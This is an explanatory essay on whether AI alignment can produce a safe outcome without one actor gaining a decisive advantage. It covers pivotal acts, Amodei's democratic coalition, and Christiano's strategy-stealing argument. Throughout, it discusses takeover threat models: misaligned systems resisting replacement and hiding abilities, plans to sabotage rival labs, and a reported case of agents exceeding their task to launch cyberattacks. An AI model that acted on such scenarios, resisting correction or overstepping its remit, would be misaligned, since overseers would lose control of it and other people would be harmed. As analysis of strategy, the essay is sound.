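# Can AI alignment lead to a safe outcome without a decisive advantage, and which research improves the odds?

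## From one aligned system to a safe world

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to try to do what its designers or users intend. It does not settle whose intentions the system should follow or whether those intentions are good. A misaligned system pursues aims that its designers did not intend, and researchers in the field fear that a sufficiently capable one could kill people on a vast scale or permanently take control of human affairs. Most technical alignment research concerns a single system and the organisation that trains it. However, many companies and several states now help build such systems, and aligning one developer's system does not by itself protect people from a misaligned system built elsewhere.

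Suppose one laboratory finds an alignment method that works, but a dozen rivals with similarly powerful systems do not use it. Some distrust the method, some find it slow or expensive, and a few have never looked at it. In a safe outcome, humanity survives and keeps lasting control over its affairs, without losing it to AI systems or to people who use them. Whether that happens depends on what the other twelve systems do, what the first laboratory can do about them, and what all thirteen owners want.

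In his *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Adam Gleave (2025) observed that more AI developers were at or near the frontier than before, even though training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars and companies had grown secretive about their methods. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had spent the year overtaking one another, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had surpassed the best systems of a year or two earlier. Writers on the subject call this a multipolar or many-actor world, in which several companies or states have AI systems of similar power and none can overrule the others.

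### Three problems that are easy to run together

By "solving alignment", most people mean making one system aligned. A safe world also requires every other system powerful enough to do great damage to be either aligned or contained. Holden Karnofsky's *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (2022) gives the two problems separate names, using an imaginary company, Magma, that believes it is close to building AI that would transform the world. Magma's alignment problem is how to align its own system. Its deployment problem is what to do with that system and when, which depends in part on how close others are to deploying powerful AI of their own.

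The third problem would persist even if every system obeyed its owner, because the owners may still ruin one another. Seth Herd's essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes how this could happen. The people who run AI projects like power, so they will probably build systems that follow their orders. If nobody stops others from doing the same, obedient systems spread, each able to improve itself. Sooner or later an owner orders a system to hide, build up its abilities and strike first. Herd compares this to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players. Each gains by attacking, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if nobody attacked. He expects the worst people to move first, since scrupulous ones hesitate to risk mass destruction. He argues from incentives, without a model or data, and grants that a handful of systems under a few governments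 might coexist for a time, as nine nuclear powers have so far.

Gleave distinguishes misalignment from misuse, in which someone uses an AI system for bad ends, and from destabilization, in which millions of systems each do more or less the right thing but together cause harm. Making AI systems more obedient addresses only misalignment. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, assigns the largest part of his probability of existential failure to problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators.

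### Decisive advantages, singletons and pivotal acts

One way to deal with the twelve rivals is to become strong enough to stop them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the necessary lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for "complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines it more strictly, as having an effective answer to every possible move by opponents. This standard is high, and what it takes to meet it changes over time. The forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so today, and that domination may require much more than the power to destroy.

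The early atomic bomb shows how hard it is to judge whether an advantage is decisive. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant proposed that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities during the first year of its monopoly. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from far greater losses in 1941 and 1942, and would more likely have overrun the rest of Europe. Both accepted that the United States could have done terrible damage, but they disagreed about whether this would have given it control.

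The most direct way for a company or state to use such a lead would be to stop all other AI programmes by force or the threat of it, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) rejects a national race for this position, partly because advanced systems will likely have goals of their own. A leader that has not solved alignment would then hand the decisive advantage to its AI system.

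Bostrom's other term, the singleton, describes a world order, however it came about. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as an order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to exert effective control over major features of its domain. A dictatorship, a powerful AI system, or a democratic world republic could qualify, as could even a moral code that enough people adopt and enforce on one another. All of these could solve global coordination problems such as arms races, but if a singleton turns bad, no outside society remains to compete with it or to serve as a refuge.

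A decisive advantage is one way to create a singleton. According to *Superintelligence*, as quoted in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), the leading project could "parlay its lead into permanent control by disabling the competing projects". The 2022 paper disputes that any step in this process is certain. Under Bostrom's broad definition, governments could also create a singleton by agreement. The claim that the world needs some authority able to halt dangerous AI projects is therefore weaker than the claim that one actor must win a race and impose that authority. Many disputes about decisive advantage concern only the second claim.

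The term "pivotal act" has two meanings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who coined it, meant an action that would make a large positive difference a billion years later, and the explainer *What are "pivotal acts"?* says he intended the act to involve powerful AI. Such an act need not hinder anyone. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a system that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at ten thousand times normal speed, so that they can work on alignment without hurry. In common use, the term means an action that greatly delays AI progress or limits who can build dangerous systems, for instance by destroying the computing hardware needed for further development. A human attack on a single laboratory might fit the common meaning but would not fit the original one. The post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* suggests that the meanings diverged because most people picked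 the term up from context and never read the definition. The debate over decisive advantage mostly uses the common meaning, and a pivotal act there is usually a single action that stops everyone else from building misaligned AI.

### How individual successes add up

Whether the first laboratory needs to stop its rivals depends on how separate successes and failures combine to determine the outcome for the world. Economists have studied a similar question for public goods, which are open to everyone and which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) applies the concept to AI and warns that shared responsibility must not dilute the accountability of the leading developers and states.

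Economists had traditionally assumed that the total amount of a public good is the sum of what individuals contribute. Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules, under which the community receives only the smallest individual contribution (weakest-link) or only the largest (best-shot). The weakest-link rule tends to apply where each person can veto the result, as when each is responsible for one link of a chain. The best-shot rule tends to apply where there is a single prize of overwhelming importance and anyone's effort might secure it.

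Both carry over to AI. Safety depends on every developer if a single misaligned system could destroy everything, but one aligned leader is enough if its system could protect everyone from all the others. Gleave leans towards the weakest link when he warns that for many risks "we're only as safe as the least safe model". His argument is strongest for misuse, because bad actors will seek out the model with the weakest safeguards.

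A third rule, the share rule, falls between these extremes: the outcome depends on the share of power that aligned systems hold. A few misaligned systems do limited harm while the aligned ones outweigh them, but the danger grows as the misaligned systems' share of computing power, money or weapons increases. *"Redundant" AI alignment*, an essay on this idea, describes a scenario in which many copies of an aligned system each act for a different person, so that if one copy gets out of control, the others can rein it in.

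The odds of a safe outcome depend heavily on which rule applies. Suppose ten developers each have a 90% chance of aligning their systems, and their successes are independent. Under best shot, the outcome is unsafe only if all ten fail, which has a probability of 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. Under the weakest link, all ten must succeed, which has a probability of 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Under the share rule, the expected share of aligned developers is 90%, but the odds depend on how large a share the aligned side needs to contain the rest. The table gives the probability of a safe outcome for several such thresholds, assuming all ten developers are equally powerful.

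| Aligned developers needed, out of ten | Independent successes | One shared method |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 (best shot) | almost 100% | 90% |
| At least 6 (a majority) | 99.8% | 90% |
| At least 8 | 93% | 90% |
| At least 9 | 74% | 90% |
| All 10 (weakest link) | 35% | 90% |

Best shot and weakest link are two ends of a scale here, just as *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes 2007) treats them in the economics of public goods. Most of the loss comes near the weakest-link end, so a world that can tolerate two misaligned developers in ten is far better off than one that can tolerate none. The assumption that developers have equal power also matters. If one developer holds 60% of all power, the aligned side has a majority only when that developer succeeds, and the chance of an aligned majority drops from 99.8% to 90%.

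The right-hand column shows the effect of a shared method. Laboratories hire from one another, read the same papers and copy what works. If all ten use one method, and it either works everywhere or fails everywhere, the chance of a safe outcome is 90% at every threshold. Partial sharing lies in between. If there is a 50% chance that the developers all succeed or fail together, and their results are otherwise independent, best shot gives 95% and weakest link about 62%. Sharing therefore helps where one failure is fatal but hurts where one success is enough, since a hidden flaw in the common method would leave no aligned system to counter the misaligned ones.

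The same reasoning applies inside a single laboratory. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines defence in depth, which means giving one system several redundant protections so that it stays safe if some of them fail. Three protections that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in a thousand if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if the same conditions defeat all three, in which case the second and third add nothing. Dung and Mai therefore treat the strategy's success as dependent on how correlated the failures are.

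If safety depends on the weakest link, the developer least likely to succeed also matters more than the leaders. If nine developers each have a 90% chance of success and a tenth has only 30%, the chance that all succeed is about 12%. Perfecting the nine would raise it to 30%, while bringing the tenth up to 90% would raise it to 35%. A laboratory with a working alignment method could therefore improve the odds more by helping its weakest rival than by making any improvement to its own system.

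These figures treat each developer's chance as fixed, but developers choose how much care to take. Hirshleifer's result is mildly encouraging because people underprovide a public good less under the weakest-link rule than under the ordinary sum. They underprovide it most under best shot, where each can wait for somebody else to act. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found this pattern in laboratory games. But Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* showed that under the weakest link, the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for everyone, because nobody gains by exceeding it. When costs differ, a newcomer may have the lowest ratio yet, so reliability tends to fall as participants join. On this model, a growing field of AI developers would become less safe even if every developer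 understood the danger.

### The positions and what divides them

Yudkowsky holds that one failure would be fatal, so a single actor must gain a decisive advantage and stop the others. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, holds that aligned systems in many hands can be enough, provided that alignment requires little sacrifice. Critch proposes a pivotal process, in which many institutions make bit by bit the change that a pivotal act would make all at once. Herd and others warn that aligned systems can still produce a bad outcome if the people they obey come into conflict.

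Much of this disagreement is about questions of fact. One is how large a lead anyone can gain and keep. That depends heavily on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano, commenting in Grace's reading group, agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the world, but otherwise saw little reason to think AI exceptional. Another question is whether many defenders can contain a few attackers, which determines how far down the table the world belongs.

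The remaining question is whether rival developers will accept the burden of making their systems safe. The usual measure of that burden is the alignment tax, which is the extra expense, delay or loss of performance that a developer incurs by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. Alignment is competitive when the tax is low enough that developers who align their systems do not fall behind those who don't. Gleave wants techniques good enough that everyone would adopt them without being asked. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a system's answers to improve it. No law requires the method, but a developer without it would be at a disadvantage. The example also shows a drawback of making safety attractive, which researchers call capability spillover. Work that makes AI systems safer may also make them more powerful or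 bring them sooner.

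## A single actor must gain the upper hand

Two different plans assume that someone must get ahead of everyone else. In one, a developer uses its AI system for a pivotal act that stops all other dangerous projects. In the other, a coalition of democracies or a careful company stays ahead of its rivals and uses its lead to work on making AI safe or to bargain with them.

### The argument for a pivotal act

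Yudkowsky made his case for a pivotal act in 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. His standard of success was low. If a powerful system could carry out one decisive engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, he would take it. Nor did he call alignment impossible in principle. He guessed that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, researchers could build an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, in about six months. His argument concerns people who have neither the textbook nor the hundred years. Its steps are roughly these:

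1. AI systems will far exceed human abilities, and a sufficiently capable misaligned one could kill everyone, even if it started with little more than an internet connection.
2. Developers must get alignment right on their first try at that level. They can learn from the failures of weaker systems, but nobody would survive to learn from this one.
3. Others will catch up. Suitable chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so about two years after the leader gains the ability to destroy the world, five other actors will have it too.
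4. If the most powerful actors all hold back, they only buy time, unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere on Earth.
5. Building only weak, safe systems does not help, because somebody else will build a strong one. A sponge is very safe, Yudkowsky remarked, but it will not stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later.
6. While few actors have such systems, one of them must therefore use its own to prevent the rest from building unaligned AI.
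7. No act weak enough to be safe is strong enough to achieve this.

It follows that somebody must align a system that has the power to kill everyone, and must succeed at the first attempt.

The third step explains why Yudkowsky was not content to let each developer do its best. Suppose every actor that gains the ability has a 90% chance of aligning its system, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fails is 10% with a single actor, 47% with six and 88% with twenty. Even if better methods raised each actor's chance of success to 99%, the chance of at least one failure among a hundred actors would be 63%. As long as the number of actors keeps growing, somebody has to cap it. This argument assumes the weakest-link rule, and the need for a cap is weaker under the share rule, where aligned systems can contain a few misaligned ones.

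Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act was to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processing units on which developers train and run most AI systems. He did not recommend it, because tiny machines would have to find chips all over the world, in surroundings so complicated that the system controlling them would be needlessly hard to align. He chose the example as a mild overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would require. He also believed that every known pivotal act was far outside what people would discuss in public, so he wanted an example he could disown.

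The example is also a test of alignment proposals. Yudkowsky would ask how a proposal could align a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. He thought many proposals fail this test immediately, either because the resulting system is too weak for the task or because the proposal gives no reason to trust a system strong enough to do it.

Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about weak acts. If people could stop all dangerous AI projects with the means they already have, they would not need AI to do it. They cannot, because the owners of those projects would resist and are about as capable as they are. A developer must therefore rely on a system that can find and carry out plans beyond its makers' abilities, and weakness would not make such a system safe. His example of a safe but useless act was releasing a language model on Twitter to make scientifically literate arguments. This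 might improve public debate, but it would not stop a rival laboratory.

Developers also cannot have a system rehearse a pivotal act, such as burning the world's GPUs, because people would notice the attempts. The system can practice millions of times, but only on harmless tasks, so its alignment must carry over from safe training to a dangerous situation it has never encountered.

Christiano rejects much of this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his reply to Yudkowsky's list. He expects early powerful systems to learn smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects, which would at first involve many people, so no single untested leap would be necessary. He also doubts that a single pivotal act is needed. Aligned systems could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned systems are, and use up the easy opportunities,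 or "free energy", that an unaligned system might otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

This exposes a gap in the argument, because many safe acts together might end the danger even if each is too weak to do so alone. Yudkowsky's best answer is again the third step, since small improvements take time to add up and a year or two may not be enough. The two men therefore disagree about pivotal acts largely because they disagree about how abruptly AI will become dangerous.

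### When every system obeys its owner

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that alignment is very hard, but Herd reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that it succeeds. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* he expects obedient, self-improving systems to spread until the most ruthless owner strikes first. He also explains why more scrupulous owners might fail to prevent this while they still could.

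If takeoff is fairly slow, the first such system will have no exotic weapons. Its owner would have to break into rivals' computers, sabotage their projects and watch the whole world so that nobody started again. The attempt could fail or escalate into a nuclear war. The owner might also lose their nerve. Herd thinks a government would be more likely than a company to act, though the risk of nuclear war would also be greater. In his median scenario, governments seize world-changing power while they can. If nobody manages a pivotal act, he expects the systems to spread.

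Better computer security does not reassure Herd, because an attacker could avoid the defended networks, hide, build factories that copy themselves, and develop new weapons until one worked. If factories were too easy to find, it could build underground or far from Earth. Herd does not estimate how long this would take or how likely others would be to notice. Eli Tyre, whose similar argument Herd cites, is more exact: the decisive technology must favour either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and someone must be able to develop and deploy it cheaply or quietly. If preparations for an attack were both expensive and conspicuous, the case for acting first would be much weaker.

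One commenter saw a contradiction in Herd's argument and concluded that either the danger or the difficulty of preventing it must be smaller than Herd supposes. If whoever attacks first wins, a well-meaning owner could carry out a pivotal act by attacking first. If a pivotal act is too hard, a ruthless owner cannot win for good either, because somebody will build a new system and displace them.

Herd agreed that the same capabilities would serve both purposes but answered that a successful act can still be difficult, bloody and dangerous. Decent people would therefore put it off, perhaps until only a much bloodier version remained possible, and the worst person might act in the meantime. His answer works because ruthless and scrupulous owners have different standards of success. A ruthless owner can count an attack as a victory even if it kills billions, as long as no rival remains, while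 a scrupulous owner needs a method that stops the rivals and spares nearly everyone else. Some attacks meet only the ruthless owner's standard, and the more of these there are, the stronger Herd's argument is.

Another commenter doubted that anybody would attempt a pivotal act, arguing that it would be illegal, that AI companies generally obey the law, and that none had given any sign of planning one. Governments seemed more likely to try, but the United States had not stopped the Soviet atomic project while it alone had the bomb. This commenter thought it unreasonable to be more than 80% confident that the American government would block every adversary's project in time. Herd moved towards the opposite view after the discussion, concluding that the danger would look so obvious to the first owners that they would probably attempt a pivotal act even if it was risky. There is little evidence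 for either forecast. The atomic precedent favours the sceptic, but it is a single case, and American leaders in the 1940s did not believe that a few more states with the bomb would mean certain disaster.

Herd hopes for a gentler outcome than sabotage. The first owners would declare a worldwide moratorium on building more such systems, share the benefits of their own systems to win over other governments, and enforce the ban with as little force as possible. They would then use their obedient systems to work out how to build one that serves human values in general.

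### A coalition that stays ahead

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" that also combines force and generosity. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they would rather stop competing than fight a stronger opponent.

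Amodei thought this necessary because he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself. AI can help either side in a conflict, and it improves surveillance and propaganda, which autocrats depend on. Others took similar positions in 2024. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) urged the United States to work with its allies to secure a "democratic advantage" in the most advanced AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that with a healthy lead over China, the United States could give up part of that lead, if necessary, to get safety right.

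The coalition tries to make rivals want to join by making membership attractive and competition hopeless, whereas a pivotal act leaves them unable to build dangerous AI even if they want to. The coalition's approach requires less power than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, at least at the start, but the rivals must be willing to bargain.

Amodei has revised the plan several times in 2026. In January he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was about to receive almost unimaginable power, with no assurance that its institutions were mature enough to use it. He argued for restricting chip sales because China was several years behind the United States in producing advanced chips in quantity, and the critical period for building powerful AI would very likely fall within those years (SiliconANGLE, 2026). But he also wanted limits on the coalition's own members. According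 to The Decoder, he argued that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and worried that autonomous weapons would leave too few "fingers on the button".

In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. This time he set out the coalition's terms. Members would share chips and chipmaking machines, coordinate their safety rules, defend each other and renounce AI-powered repression, while keeping full authority over their own affairs. The coalition would begin with democracies but admit any country that met its standards, and ideally the whole world would join.

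Anthropic had long tried to be the careful company in this plan, showing that a cautious developer can succeed commercially and so pushing its competitors to compete on safety. But by September, Amodei no longer thought that investing in safety was enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that the leading developers must also improve their systems more slowly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and OpenAI agents had gone beyond their assigned task and carried out cyberattacks against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He believed that even an extra year or two of alignment work, before systems reached critical abilities, could greatly reduce the risk.

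He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each leading company. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He continued to support chip restrictions and stronger protection against the theft of AI models, so that the slowdown would not allow China to overtake.

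That condition limits how much safety the coalition can gain from its lead, because time spent on safety research reduces the lead it can use as leverage. Suppose the coalition is two years ahead of a rival that progresses at the same speed. If it stops for eighteen months to work on alignment, it will be only six months ahead when it resumes. If it wants to keep a full year's lead to bargain with, it can pause for one year or run at half speed for two. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei has acknowledged that the lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down among themselves.

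The coalition can also loosen the constraint by slowing its rival. Chip restrictions do this without the rival's consent. An agreement to slow down would also reduce the need for a lead, but each side would have to believe that the other was complying.

### How the plan looks to everyone else

The plans described so far treat rivals mainly as obstacles. Critch objected, also in 2022, that rivals can see what is being prepared. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted an AI laboratory to shut down all others by force, and he asked what would happen to an institution that spent years preparing to do so.

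An organisation seeking the upper hand would first have difficulty hiring, since its staff must accept an adversarial stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions would not want to cooperate with it. As it grew, its members would know one another less well and begin to suspect newcomers who disagreed with the plan. If they gained a powerful and dangerous technology, they would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could stop them or defend themselves.

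The intention would also give competitors more reason to race and take risks. Employees leave and talk, so other developers would learn that the laboratory was prepared to invade their property, and might fear for their own safety. All these harms would arise even if nobody ever attempted the act.

Critch accepted that advanced AI could cause human extinction and that, if the world let other projects continue, one of them would eventually build an unsafe system. He denied that the first laboratory must therefore stop them itself. Long before it had the power to do so, it could demonstrate new capabilities to influential outsiders who had doubted them, and those outsiders could help to regulate the technology. Critch favoured developing tools that could destroy AI hardware in an emergency, such as a system escaping onto the internet, but he objected to AI developers planning to build those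 tools themselves.

A commenter on Critch's essay described the choice as a trade-off between technical ability and political power. A group with unlimited amounts of either would not need the other, but any real group has limited amounts of both, and the less it has of one, the more it needs of the other. Critch liked this description.

The main weakness of Critch's alternative is that outsiders may not respond. Christiano also rejects pivotal acts, but he grants that the world might react to a recognised danger in a totally unproductive way, and says that the COVID-19 pandemic lowered his confidence further. The events of September 2026 were a modest test. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that, after the attack on Hugging Face and Amodei's essay, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for Amodei's proposal. President Trump,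 the politician whose help the companies most needed, opposed slowing down, arguing that the United States could not risk losing its lead over China. The result supports Critch only in part, because the visible danger moved the competing companies but did not change Trump's position.

Christiano's own objection is about what happens after a pivotal act succeeds. Many of the acts Yudkowsky discusses require a laboratory to gain overwhelming power and then use it for something limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers. But the same power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order. Christiano thinks states would rightly see this as a threat to their existence and respond strongly. He also believes Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret.

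Yudkowsky could reply that relying on governments to restrict AI is worse. Christiano admits that getting them to do so would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he considers it much more probable than humanity's survival is on Yudkowsky's own estimates, which include an overwhelming risk that the powerful system is misaligned. Someone who prefers the pivotal act must therefore be extremely confident that ordinary politics will fail. Christiano sees no sign that Yudkowsky knows enough about government to justify such confidence, and his argument on this point is stronger. Pessimism about governments is reasonable, but it isn't enough to justify a plan that could fail at alignment, secrecy and self-restraint.

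The same objection applies less severely to Amodei's coalition, because several sovereign states can restrain one another in a way the managers of a single laboratory cannot. In his June essay, Amodei also proposed domestic safeguards, including a ban on fully autonomous weapons in law enforcement, and said he worried that neither governments nor companies could safely be trusted with such capable AI on their own. But these safeguards mostly protect people inside the coalition. Countries outside it would have to trust a group with overwhelming military superiority to keep its promises to them.

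Critics also say that seeking a lead speeds up the race and makes agreement harder. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, argues that seeking one is against America's security interests, regardless of ethics or geopolitical preferences. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. In a letter to the Straits Times, Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei has called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". China's Global Times, quoted by Alberto, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

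Amodei answers that if careful developers held back alone, they would leave AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. That is a strong argument against stopping unilaterally, and Bauschard accepts it, but it gives less support to the idea that trying to extend the lead is safe. If China expects to be as outmatched as the swordsmen in Amodei's comparison, it has strong reason to speed up, steal what it can or threaten force before the gap becomes too wide. The offer of membership reduces this danger only if China's leaders believe it and can bear to accept it.

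The coalition also has a problem at home, because its leader must value the lead and still be willing to give some of it up for safety. Kumari reports Trump's position as "whoever wins AI wins". A politician who believes this will treat every month ahead of China as too valuable to give up, including the months that Amodei wants for alignment. A country can therefore seek the lead and refuse to use it for safety for the same reason. This does not refute the coalition strategy, but its defenders should say in advance how much of the lead the coalition will use for safety and who will make it do so.

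### Yudkowsky's turn to a halt

Even in 2022, Yudkowsky treated the pivotal act more as a measure of how much alignment would have to achieve than as a plan he expected someone to carry out. He thought researchers were not on course to achieve that much. If nobody can align a system strong enough to stop the others, his argument leaves only the option he had set aside in the fourth step, a complete stop to progress everywhere, which he now calls for.

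Yudkowsky told the New York Times that he would call his book a success if it contributed to an effective international treaty shutting AI down, and that anything else would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death" (quoted in The Decoder, *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, has taken the same position. MIRI (2026) points to widespread calls for an international agreement prohibiting superintelligence, and holds that building it with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe.

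A treaty would leave most of his premises in place. One misaligned superintelligence would still be fatal, so every serious attempt to build one would still have to stop. But many governments, rather than a single actor, would stop these attempts, and doing so would no longer require a superhuman AI.

Yudkowsky thinks today's researchers would need more than the extra time the halt provides. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, he denied thinking that people can solve alignment on paper. He wrote that guessing the solution would be impossibly hard, even with some practice on weak, safe systems, and that "humanity needs to back off and augment intelligence before proceeding". People would first make some humans much more intelligent, and those humans would decide how to solve alignment. When readers asked how, he replied that any group that still needed his hints should wait and augment harder.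 This resembles his older example of a pivotal act, in which fast copies of fifty researchers work on the problem. In both cases, more capable researchers do the work after someone has removed the time pressure.

Readers of the comment disagreed about whether enhancing human intelligence is safer than working with AI. One quoted the objection that anyone who fears machines smarter than people should also be uneasy about humans of IQ 300 who keep their ordinary animal instincts and desire for status. Another answered that humans already care about each other to some extent, and would probably continue to if their brains were not changed too radically. An AI model may produce kind answers by a mechanism that has nothing to do with caring. This difference supports modest enhancement better than extreme enhancement, and nobody knows how much intelligence the problem requires. Improving human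 brains could also take far longer than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. MIRI, by contrast, wants the delay to last "for as long as necessary".

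## Aligned systems in many hands can be enough

Under Christiano's plan, many people, companies and governments would have aligned AI systems about as capable as any unaligned system they could have built instead, and would use them for ordinary work. If aligned systems do most of the world's research, production and policing, a misaligned one will have few opportunities to do harm, and nobody will have to seize control of the world or halt AI development worldwide to stop it.

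The plan follows from how Christiano expects AI to go wrong. In an interview with Filan (2021), he said that a misaligned system is not so different from a bad employee, and that the danger comes from how many there would be. He imagined ten billion people alongside 100 billion human-level AI systems, which do almost all the important intellectual work and run most of the armies that matter. If these systems have goals that people do not share, people cannot easily replace them, because nothing else does the work as efficiently and because the systems could resist being replaced. His default picture is a gradual loss of control, in which humans resemble a very rich person who keeps giving orders, sees nothing come of them and never finds out whom to hold responsible. On this view, the outcome depends on whether most of the systems are aligned, because billions of aligned systems can help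 to manage a few misaligned ones.

### Shortening the dangerous period

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano prefers everyday work to a pivotal act. This work would shorten the period in which an unaligned system might take over. Progress in alignment research leads developers to build fewer misaligned systems later, and convincing demonstrations of the danger make it easier for people to agree on restraint. Using up free energy slows the misaligned systems that appear anyway.

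That energy might be unrepaired software, idle computers or easy inventions that nobody has thought of. When these are plentiful, a misaligned system can grow very quickly by exploiting them. If slightly weaker aligned systems have already repaired the software, rented the computers and made the inventions, the misaligned system has to compete for everything it wants. A commenter on the dispute pointed out that this also affects anyone planning a pivotal act. Slightly weaker AI systems will already have taken the easy opportunities, so well-meaning actors would also need a system that can compete.

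All this assumes that weaker systems arrive well before overwhelming ones. Christiano thinks they will, because developers keep training their systems to do impressive things, and this training weeds out any system that hides its abilities. In his view, before an AI system can design molecular machines, others will have done something slightly less impressive, and by then they will have either transformed human research or killed people by more ordinary means. He also expects self-improvement to be gradual, with AI systems doing AI research much as people do and getting a little better each year. By the time they double the pace of AI research, he expects them to be able to speed up alignment research too.

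Christiano told Filan that he expected one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance of the transition taking only about a month. Christiano based his estimate on the cost of getting an AI system to do a given task, which halves in roughly a year. This matters little while AI does a small part of the world's work, but once AI systems replace workers, halving the cost is like doubling the workforce, apart from bottlenecks elsewhere.

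A month would leave aligned systems little time to improve alignment methods or use up free energy, while five years could be plenty, especially if they work much faster than people. But Christiano sees "a real chance" that the world will become unrecognisable within months of AI having a large impact on it, and he accepts that a catastrophe could look like a sudden coup. His plan is therefore a bet on the more gradual cases.

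### Why the research goal is competitiveness

Yudkowsky judges an alignment proposal by whether it could produce a system that carries out a pivotal act. Christiano would rather have researchers work on competitive AI that does not disempower humanity, and he summarizes a good outcome as "like humans but faster". He wants aligned systems to run factories, write software and manage militaries about as well as unaligned ones would, so that most of humanity can hold its own against a smaller coalition that uses unaligned AI freely. Aligned systems would also help negotiate and enforce agreements between laboratories, make policy, and respond to new technological risks.

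Researchers can pursue this goal without having to predict which task will save the world. Christiano compares demands for a detailed account of the later stages to asking somebody in 1600 to talk about the year 2000. Researchers can instead measure how much an alignment method lowers performance today, and try to reduce that loss.

Christiano's aligned systems must also do nearly everything that unaligned systems do, at nearly the same cost, for as long as the competition lasts. A system built for a pivotal act only has to work once, on one narrow task, and can be slow, expensive and useless for everything else. Christiano's systems do not have to be better than unaligned ones, though, if their owners start with most of the world's resources.

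### Copying the other side's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) named the premise that makes equality sufficient. The name comes from a mathematical argument about some two-player games, such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move is never a disadvantage. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then use that same strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible. The second player therefore has no such strategy, and proving this doesn't require knowing how to play well.

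Christiano assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use an analogous one and gain a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later how to use it. People need this flexibility because they do not yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an unaligned AI may have a fixed aim from the start.

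Suppose humans with aligned systems control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. The humans can be treated as 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If the AI finds a good way to gain influence, every group can copy it. Since all hundred players then have equal resources and the same strategy, each can expect a hundredth of the influence over the future, which gives humanity 99%. Humanity could do even better because the groups can cooperate, for instance to shut down the unaligned AI. This argument builds on earlier work by the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor.

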